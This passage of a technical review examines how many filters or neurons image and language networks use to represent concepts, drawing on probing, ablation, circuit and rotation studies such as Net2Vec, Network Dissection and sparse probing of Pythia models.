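The figure of 128 for colours is partly a result of the method. Each filter is active at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset, and a combination can mark a position only if at least one of its filters is active there. The combination therefore needs at least 20 filters to cover a colour that fills 10% of positions, even if they all respond only to that colour. The figure of 8 for materials and parts is also doubtful, because their scores fell when more filters became available. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this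 drop to unstable training, so better training might have raised both the scores and the number of useful filters.

The number of filters a single concept needs can depend heavily on the task. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, "cow" needed 100 filters to reach 90% of full performance. In Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation results for the same 20 classes, scores for "cow" and "bird" peaked with a small number of filters and fell slightly as more were added, while scores for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving. Telling a cropped cow from a cropped horse or sheep may require many small clues that are unnecessary for outlining a cow in a field.

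Filters that detect a concept well by themselves also tend to get larger weights in the combination. For 82% of concepts in layer 5, a filter's own IoU was significantly correlated with its weight, once negative weights were set to zero.

### Filters that serve many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each filter was the best one for. In the first layer, around 15% of the 64 filters were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification, while other filters were not the best for any concept in classification. If the concepts were spread evenly, each filter would be the best for about 11 concepts in segmentation and 19 in classification.

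The best filter for a concept can still detect it poorly. One first-layer filter was the best available for 25 concepts, including "aquarium", "swimming pool", "sea" and "tank". Its IoU was 0.25 for "aquarium" but only 0.0001 for "tank". The filter perhaps responds to blue, and no first-layer filter can outline a tank.

Under a stricter test, which required an IoU above 0.15 on both training and new images, Fong and Vedaldi found 13 filters in the last convolutional layer that matched two or more concepts. Most of the combinations make sense. One filter matched "horse", "sheep" and "cow", and seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal. Another matched "dotted", "polka-dotted", "perforated" and "honeycombed". A third matched "bicycle", "steering wheel", "paisley" and "labyrinth", which look unrelated but share circles and swirls. A filter can therefore match several labels while responding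 to a single feature that isn't in the list of concepts, so counting labels per filter overstates how polysemantic the filters are.

The scoring method may add to the overlap between the filters used for different concepts. Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation score for a concept uses only images that contain it, so a filter's score for "cow" doesn't fall if the filter also responds to sheep in images without cows.

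The training task also matters. Self-supervised networks learn without human labels, for instance by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame or by tracking moving patches. In five such networks built on AlexNet, combinations of filters improved on the best single filter by a factor of five to six, compared with two to four for networks trained on labels. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that self-supervised networks encode BRODEN concepts in a more distributed way. That is plausible, but the ratio can also be large because the best single filter is weak. Bau and colleagues had already found that self-supervised networks have many texture detectors and few object detectors, so their best filter for an object may be poor.

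### Why a filter's top images mislead

Before these measurements, researchers often judged a filter by the images that activate it most, so a filter whose top ten images were all dogs might be called a "dog filter". Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that those ten images don't show how the filter responds to the thousands of other dogs in the dataset.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore looked at the IoU on each image separately. With the best single filter for "dog" or "train", many images that contained the object scored 0, often because the filter's activation never reached its top 0.5% anywhere in the image. They sorted the images with nonzero scores and displayed one from each tenth of the range. For dogs and aeroplanes, the regions marked by the learned combination were informative for most of the range, including the lowest tenth, while those marked by the single filter made sense only near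 the top.

Even a filter's top-ranked images can be misleading. For the filter that best segments trains, the first image containing a train ranked 27th, so anyone who named the filter from its top ten images would not have connected it with trains.

### Splitting a neuron into directions

The images that most activate a neuron can still be a useful starting point if they fall into distinct groups. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used such images to split polysemantic neurons in Inception V3, a convolutional network, into separate concept vectors. They took the top 100 images for a neuron and grouped them by how similar their activations were across all 2,048 filters of the layer. They then averaged the activations in each group and scaled the result to length 1 to get a concept vector.

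Neuron 35, for example, responds to both apples and sports fields. The method gave a separate vector for each, with images of apples furthest along one and sports scenes furthest along the other. The number of concepts found in a neuron depends partly on how similar the researcher requires images to be to count as a group. Neuron 1 responds to underwater pictures, and the method either left them as one concept or separated scuba divers from general underwater scenes, depending on this requirement.

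O'Mahony and colleagues showed eight people images for the same vector along with one from a different group, and asked them to spot the one that didn't belong. The participants succeeded every time, and they agreed with proposed labels 97% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only the first eight neurons and a handful of questions.

The vectors can't be used to count the filters a concept uses. The layer's activations are never negative, so the average over any group of images puts positive weight on almost every filter that is ever active. The method doesn't subtract the average for other images, as a difference of means does, so the vectors for apples and sports would use most of the layer's filters even if only a few distinguished the two. The images in a group also lie closer to their own average than to the neuron's axis, which is unsurprising for a similar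 reason.

### What happens when researchers remove filters

A filter can detect a concept even if the network doesn't use that filter's output. Researchers test whether the network uses a filter by setting the filter's activations to zero (ablation) and seeing how the network's output changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to challenge the focus on selective neurons. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

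(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. If selective neurons do the important work, removing them should do the most damage.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing more selective neurons did not do more damage. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters mattered less. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters did no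 more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A filter that responds only to wheels, for example, is very selective for a concept, but its class selectivity may be low because it is active for cars, buses and bicycles.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that measuring only overall accuracy misses large losses in individual classes. When they removed a filter that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. With 365 classes, a loss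 of 50 points in one of them lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Some drop is expected by chance when taking the largest across 365 classes, but removing random directions instead of filters did less damage. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity is a poor guide to a filter's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it is a good guide to the largest drop in any single class. The two papers' measurements are compatible, and the reply shows that the original conclusion was too broad.

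Image networks rarely rely on a single filter to recognize a class. When Zhou and colleagues removed the filters that mattered most to a class's accuracy one after another, that accuracy fell by about 28 points after five filters and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random filters had a negligible effect.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a small set is also sufficient. They used a VGG16 that recognises the same 365 kinds of places. The four most important filters for "ski resort" in its last convolutional layer respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other places; guessing gives 50%.

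| Filters left in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 filters most important for each class left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The filters were ranked on training images and the effects measured on new ones, so the result doesn't come from choosing and testing filters on the same images. About 4% of the layer's filters are both necessary and nearly sufficient for telling one kind of place from the rest. The network recognises a ski resort by combining filters for simpler things, much as in the fire engine example.

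The same study changed filters in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree filters erased more than half of the tree pixels and revealed the parts of the buildings behind the trees. Some trees remained, so those 20 filters were not the network's whole representation of trees. Activating 20 door filters added doors where a door would make sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky.

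If two filters are redundant and carry the same signal, ablating either one may have no effect even though the network depends on that signal. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives this as one reason the earlier studies conflict. It also points out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that networks don't need class-selective neurons and sometimes do better with less selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters in the first rounds of training. These results concern selectivity for classes, so a network may still need filters for concepts such as wheels or snow.

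### Vision transformers

Researchers still use Net2Vec's approach. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) uses both the original version and a newer one that fits a separate vector for each image, so that one set of weights doesn't have to suit every example of a concept.

Filter counts are harder to extend to vision transformers, because it isn't obvious what corresponds to a filter. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and keeps a vector for each one. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats every coordinate of every patch's vector as a separate neuron, which gives up to 197 × 768, or about 151,000, neurons. Counting each coordinate once for all patches, as Net2Vec does with filters, gives 768.

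*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) took the second approach and labelled 768 neurons in each block of four 12-block vision transformers. These neurons are the outputs that each MLP adds to the residual stream, so they are not MLP neurons in the sense used for language models. Each neuron's label was whichever of 20,000 common English words best fitted the images that activated it most, according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

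Early layers had fewer than 100 distinct labels, mostly for colours and textures, and late layers had about twice as many, with more objects and animals. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons had the label "green", while most labels in late layers appeared only once or twice. This resembles the progression in convolutional networks. But these counts don't show how many neurons a concept needs, because one of the 19 might be enough to detect green or all 19 might be necessary. The labels also depend on the images that activate each neuron most, so they have the weaknesses that Fong and Vedaldi found. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the labels that fitted better than the average for the layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 neurons per layer. That number mostly reflects the cutoff, so it isn't an estimate of how many neurons are interpretable.

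Much recent work doesn't study individual neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) regarded neurons as too polysemantic for a fair comparison of six vision transformers, so they tested features from sparse autoencoders with 377 people. They also found that people can beat chance on an older test of single neurons by ruling out the wrong answer, without knowing what the neuron responds to. In that test, people study a neuron's most and least activating images and then choose which of two new images activates it. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one convolutional network, compared with 50% for guessing.

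The evidence on whether sparse autoencoders improve on neurons in vision models is inconclusive, according to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests on vision transformers, standard measures of a sparse autoencoder's quality, including how few features are active at once, did not correlate with each other or with a score for how well a language model could explain each feature. A sparser code therefore did not guarantee features that people would find easier to understand.

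## How many neurons a language model uses for a concept

A single MLP neuron can detect French text, and the summed activations of three can detect the phrase "social security". Detecting false statements took about a thousand neurons in the same family of models, and concept vectors in the residual stream typically spread over hundreds of coordinates. These numbers differ partly because some concepts need more neurons than others, and partly because researchers measured different things in different parts of the network.

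### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for over 100 concepts in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, such as their occupation. The smallest model has 2,048 neurons in each of its 6 layers, and the largest has 16,384 in each of its 32 layers.

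For each feature and layer, they trained k-sparse probes with k from 1 to 256. For properties of a whole text, such as its language, the probe's input was each neuron's average activation over the text. After this averaging, a neuron that responds only to French nouns can look like one that responds to all French words, so they also examined activations on individual tokens.

They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true examples that it detects):

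F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a probe labels 50 texts as French, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 French texts, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Accuracy would be misleading because only about one text in nine was French, so a probe that labeled no texts as French would be right 89% of the time.

Precision and recall, the two parts of the score, also hint at what a neuron responds to. One neuron in the largest model had high recall but low precision for passive verbs. It responded to all of them, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some other participles, so its concept was close to the grammatical category but broader.

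The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. For example, if the positive examples are politicians' names and the negatives are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will separate the two sets well. If the negatives are other people's names instead, a neuron that responds to anything political, including the names of parties, will separate them well.

### Choosing the neurons

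Even the smallest model has 1.4 billion possible sets of three neurons in each layer. The quickest way to choose k neurons is to score each neuron separately and keep the k with the highest scores. The score can be the difference between the neuron's average activations with and without the concept, or the mutual information, which measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. The score can also be the size of the neuron's weight in a classifier with an L1 penalty.

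Antverg and Belinkov (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, warned that studies of this kind confuse the quality of a neuron ranking with the quality of the probe. For example, a poor probe might score 80% on the ten best neurons, while a better probe scores 85% on ten worse ones. Someone comparing only the scores would then choose the worse ranking.

Gurnee and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on the chosen neurons, whichever method had chosen them. They also added optimal sparse probing, which searches for the best set of k neurons and proves that no other set does better on the training data. This is feasible only for small k, so for larger k they used adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until k are left.

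To save time, both methods start by discarding neurons whose average activation barely differs between the two classes, so the proof covers only the neurons that remain. This filter can discard useful neurons. In the earlier dog example, it would discard neuron B, which cancels the effect of brightness. The number of neurons a sparse probe uses is therefore an upper limit on the number needed, since a smaller set may exist among combinations the search never tried.

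A good ranking also doesn't show that the model uses the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predict a person's gender, their occupation and whether they are alive, but ablating these neurons one at a time barely affected the model's ability to classify people by those properties. Other neurons may carry the same information, or an earlier layer may already have supplied the answer.

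### Compound words in early layers

"Social security" means something different from "social" and "security" separately, but a language model receives it as two tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 such compound words. For each, they collected 2,000 short passages that end with the compound, 4,000 that end with the first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that end with a different first word followed by the second word.

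Many single neurons separated the compound from these alternatives almost perfectly, but the alternatives were too narrow a set of negative examples to show that one neuron is enough. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responds to the end of "prime factors" and also to the word piece "Coven" after "International".

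Adding the activations of three such neurons can distinguish "social security" from other phrases. In an idealised version, each neuron has an activation of 1 for "social security" and for hundreds of other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the actual sums separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the sample. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two phrases never activate the neurons at the same time.

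The model may still use more than three neurons. For most compound words, one to five neurons stood out, but all of the 50 best neurons in the layer had high F1 scores. As k increased, the probe's error on new examples fell steadily and then levelled off. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the value of k where this happens may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the phrase. That is plausible, but the model may also use near-copies of neurons already in the probe, and adding those would not improve the probe.

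They interpret the compound words as evidence of superposition, since English has far more phrases than the models have neurons. The single neurons also did better than random mixtures of neurons. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to combine large input weights with large negative biases. Theory predicts this combination for superposition. A large negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its inputs match closely. This evidence is indirect, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves prove superposition.

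*Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) examined 12-layer models and found that fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons in any layer distinguished between the senses of an ambiguous word. Probes on these neurons identified the sense with over 90% accuracy, while probes on neurons that did not distinguish senses were close to chance.

### Neurons for French and Go code

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that respond to the context of a whole passage. One is active on French text, another on documents from the US patent office, and a third on code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responds to it only in Go code. The neuron may help the model distinguish tokens that look the same but behave differently across languages.

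If a model uses a French neuron, ablating that neuron should increase the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) on French text. Ablating one French neuron raised this loss by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The loss on other text hardly changed in either model.

The largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result shows that a neuron can be nearly dedicated to French without being the model's only representation of it. One neuron may be enough to detect the concept even though the model relies on many others when it uses the concept.

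It is also hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. The French neuron responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. Rare exceptions are even harder to find. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score.

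Not every concept had a small set of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to false statements, using true and false completions of factual sentences. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it was 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected the model's response to a surprising word rather than falsehood itself.

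### What changes in larger models

On average, larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to reach a given F1 score, but the trend varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as the models grew, while detection of parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple properties of the text, such as capitalisation, were easiest to detect with few neurons in the smallest models.

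Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. A larger model can learn rarer features, so a concept that had no neuron in a small model may get one. It can also split a broad concept into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "capital letters" then needs several neurons, even though each neuron is more specific.

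Each model's reported score is also the best over its layers, and the largest model has 32 layers while the smallest has 6. The maximum over more layers would tend to be higher even if each layer represented concepts in the same way. So the average trend is weaker evidence than the patterns for individual concepts, such as the splitting of capital letters.

### Counting the neurons that affect the output

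A circuit is a set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Its size is the number of units that matter for the model's output, whereas probing identifies units that help an outside classifier. Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, where they measured how much more strongly the model favours "are" over "is" after a phrase like "The parents". Each phrase is paired with one that takes the other verb, such as "The parent".

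Ablating every neuron in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so they estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes:

attribution = (activation for "parents" − activation for "parent") × gradient

A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.5 gets an attribution of 1. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest average attribution over 300 pairs of sentences.

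The gradient may not stay at 0.5 between the two activations, so integrated gradients, a common method, averages it over several steps from one activation to the other. Arora and colleagues used ten steps and compared this method with RelP, which treats the attention pattern and parts of the other nonlinear operations as constants, fixed at their values for the sentence. This simplifies the network enough that one gradient calculation suffices. RelP uses the simplified network only to rank the neurons, and the tests of the circuit use the original network.

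To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the circuit and kept the rest. If the preference then falls to 0.4, the score is 0.1. They call this score completeness, and its best value is 0. It is unrelated to Eastwood and Williams's measure of the same name.

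With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total, were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, on sentences that the researchers hadn't used to choose the neurons. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The paper's headline figure of about a hundred is for controlling the model's behaviour, which is a looser standard.

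The number is small partly because of the task. A neuron that responds in the same way to "parent" and "parents" has zero attribution, even if the model uses it to identify the word as a noun. Fixing that neuron at its average does little harm because the test sentences all follow the same few patterns. The 200 neurons therefore encode the difference between singular and plural, while the rest of the network processes what the sentences have in common. When Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons without using the paired sentences, small circuits of MLP neurons still outperformed the other neuron-based choices.

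### Why earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders

Earlier circuit studies had concluded that circuits made of neurons must be much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. According to Arora and colleagues, those studies compared the features with the wrong units. An MLP calculates its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. The earlier studies treated the coordinates of this output as neurons.

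With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the activations' privileged basis, which the outputs lack. They also tested the coordinates of attention outputs and of the residual stream, and features from sparse autoencoders trained on these and on MLP outputs. The sparse autoencoders had a small advantage over MLP activations with integrated gradients, but not with RelP.

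The result is strong evidence against the claim that neurons can't be a useful basis for circuits. But it covers only subject–verb agreement, a narrow grammatical choice, so other concepts may not have small circuits. Other researchers get small circuits by training transformers to have mostly zero weights, but Llama was trained without this constraint.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons had high attributions, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. When they suppressed the two neurons in the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of another neuron alone, from the "say a capital" group, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

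These cases show that a few neurons can control one step in a model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because the researchers chose the 23 by hand and left out the other 234. Facts also seem harder to disrupt than reasoning steps. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

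### Whether neurons are already clean units

In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. The essay's working hypothesis is that networks rarely combine concepts arbitrarily, and that most neurons that look polysemantic have grown from one concept into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

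Neurons in current language models can have both large positive and large negative activations, and the essay counts these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all changed between the two studies, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

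The 90% figure depends on two judgements, as Cammarata acknowledges. The first is how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The second is what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. A researcher with enough freedom to describe what a set of examples has in common could find one job for almost any neuron, so the description must also predict new activations.

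The essay drew praise and criticism, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Hilton's point is compatible with the essay's main claim, because knowing what each part of a machine does is only a first step towards understanding how the parts work together.

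*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study co-authored by Cammarata, supplied tests that the essay lacked. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate, though the comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out. In a harder test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. These estimates reversed 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that the method could have reversed.

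When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every input, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports the decision to concentrate on strong activations, but activation sparsity doesn't show how many neurons the model uses for a concept. They found that most neurons have a single dominant role, but describe some as genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap's results, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, add support from outside Goodfire. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated questions about the author of a Gospel and about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

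Even if every neuron had only one role, a language model could use many neurons to represent a concept like capital letters. The 2026 work makes it more credible that individual neurons have interpretable roles, but it doesn't give a general estimate of how many neurons a model uses for a typical concept.

### Dense vectors in the residual stream

Concept vectors in the residual stream are much less concentrated than these results for MLP neurons might suggest. Scherbakov and colleagues found median participation ratios in the hundreds in the middle layers. How they obtained the vectors matters, because the participation ratio would be a poor guide to their concentration if the vectors were mostly noise.

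Each vector is the difference between the mean activations on stories about two opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. For each of the 1,036 pairs of opposites, two language models wrote 1,000 stories per side, in five languages and ten genres. The two stories in a matched pair share a setting and characters. Scherbakov and colleagues left out the first 50 tokens of each story when they averaged the activations. Vectors computed without one of the languages still separated the stories in that language with a median AUROC of at least 0.997.

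To test how stable the directions are, each vector was fitted twice on separate sets of stories, and the two results were compared by cosine. If both vectors contain the same signal and equal amounts of unrelated noise, the cosine is roughly the signal's share of each vector's squared length. The last column of the table uses this relation to estimate the noise's share.

| Stories per side | Cosine between the two vectors | Estimated share of noise |
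|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 53% to 61% |
| 128 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 7% to 9% |
| 500 (half the full set) | 0.994 to 0.995 | about 0.5% |

The first two rows fit this explanation well. With 16 times as many stories, the noise should be 16 times smaller relative to the signal, which predicts a cosine between 0.91 and 0.93. So little noise remains with the full set that a shortage of stories can't explain why the vectors are dense.

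A vector can detect a concept well long before its direction is stable. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC on new stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. The noise in the vector points in directions mostly unrelated to the concept, so it makes the scores noisier without reversing them. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a vector is precise enough for counting its coordinates.

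Adding more stories can't remove a consistent difference in vocabulary between the two sides. In the English stories, word counts alone separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore took ten concepts, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with bland nouns such as "thing" and "place", and fitted the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the lowest cosine was 0.78. So most of the vectors depend little on a short list of words, though the two sides may still differ more subtly in style.

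### How a few neurons produce a dense vector

An MLP neuron affects the residual stream by adding its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, called its output vector. This vector usually has weights on all of the stream's coordinates. Suppose an MLP has three neurons, the residual stream has four coordinates, and the first neuron's output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A concept raises this neuron's activation by 2 and doesn't change the others. The concept's direction among the MLP neurons is (2, 0, 0), with a participation ratio of 1. The change in the residual stream is

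2 × (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (1, −1, 1, 1)

which has a participation ratio of 4, the highest possible value for four coordinates.

A neuron in a later layer can read this dense vector just as easily. If its input weights are also (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), its weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the size of the original change. The concept therefore passes from one neuron to another through a vector that is nonzero in every coordinate of the residual stream.

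The same example shows why Arora and colleagues' circuits were so much larger when they used MLP outputs. Keeping the first MLP neuron preserves the whole signal, but keeping one coordinate of the output preserves only a quarter of its squared length. Llama's MLP output has 4,096 coordinates. If a neuron's output vector resembles a random direction, its participation ratio is about 1,365, so a single neuron can produce a denser vector than the typical concept vector Scherbakov and colleagues measured.

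The participation ratio in the residual stream therefore doesn't measure how many MLP neurons contributed to a concept. The vector for compassion could be the output of one neuron or the sum of thousands, along with contributions from the attention layers. Thousands may be more likely for such a broad concept, since stories about compassion differ from stories about cruelty in many ways, whereas "parent" and "parents" differ only in grammatical number. To find out, researchers would have to fit the compassion vector to MLP activations and test how many neurons it needs.

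Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so researchers can steer a model with that vector without fitting a concept vector first. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but did better than searches for keywords or similar passages.

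## Whether neuron axes carry more meaning than rotated axes

Researchers usually rotate a layer's axes and check whether single axes still match concepts to test whether neurons are special. Finding a neuron that detects French text isn't enough, because random mixtures of neurons might detect French just as well. In one layer of AlexNet, 80% fewer concepts matched a single axis after rotation. In the residual stream of language models, rotation makes single axes only slightly worse at matching concepts, but it does so in almost every comparison researchers have made.

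### The rotation test

A rotation replaces each activation vector x with Qx, where Q is a matrix that turns all the axes together. As in the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, distances stay the same and a linear classifier loses nothing, because its weights w can rotate along with the activations:

(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x

Rotating a layer's activations preserves the information in them, and the rest of the network would work as before if the next layer first reversed the rotation. So if single axes match concepts less well after a rotation, the reason must be the choice of axes.

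Researchers pick a random rotation by filling a square matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution, then adjusting its columns until they all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Any rotation in a space with many dimensions splits into turns within separate planes, each by its own angle. Researchers can therefore rotate the axes part of the way by multiplying all these angles by a number α. The resulting rotation, Q^α, leaves the neuron axes in place at α = 0, turns each plane by half its angle at α = 0.5, and is the full random rotation at α = 1.

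Rotating a layer's axes can remove its detectors while preserving all the information. Suppose a layer has 256 filters with independent noise, dogs cover 1% of positions, and a dog raises one filter's activation by 5 standard deviations. On that filter's axis, the top 0.5% of positions are all dogs, and their IoU with the dog regions is 0.5. After a random rotation, even the axis closest to the dog filter gives it a weight of only about 0.19. A dog then raises the activation on that axis by about one standard deviation, and the IoU falls to about 0.03, below Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. A linear classifier could still find the dogs by recombining the rotated axes.

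The test can mislead if some neurons vary far more than others. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 768 has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1. After a random rotation, that neuron accounts for about 93% of the variance of an average rotated axis. The rotated axes are then nearly copies of each other, and the original axes will look better even if the other 767 neurons are arbitrary. Giving all the neurons the same variance before the rotation avoids this.

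### Axes that recur and axes that mean something

De Varda and colleagues point out that people who call neurons special may be making either of two claims. The first is that separately trained networks end up with the same neuron axes, and the second is that these axes match concepts people can name.

Neurons could recur across networks without matching human concepts, or match human concepts without recurring. Every network might develop a neuron that responds to the same odd mixture of fur, shadows and diagonal lines, which isn't on any human list of concepts. Or one network might have neurons for colours and another neurons for shapes, so both would have meaningful axes that don't correspond. Testing whether axes recur requires only a second network, while testing whether they match human concepts requires labels. The rotation test works for both, since a researcher can rotate one network's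 axes and measure how well each one matches the other network's neurons or the labels.

### The dispute over image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the best-known case that individual neurons carry no more meaning than random directions. In networks trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they collected the images that most activated a neuron in a high layer and the images that lay furthest along a random direction in the same layer. To the eye, the images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual neurons, contains the semantic information.

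Four years later, Bau and colleagues still described this as the default assumption. They tested it on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, by counting how many BRODEN concepts had at least one detector among the 256 filters. If most directions were interpretable, a rotation would change which concepts had detectors but not how many. Instead, a full random rotation reduced the number by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it less. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found a drop in both networks they rotated.

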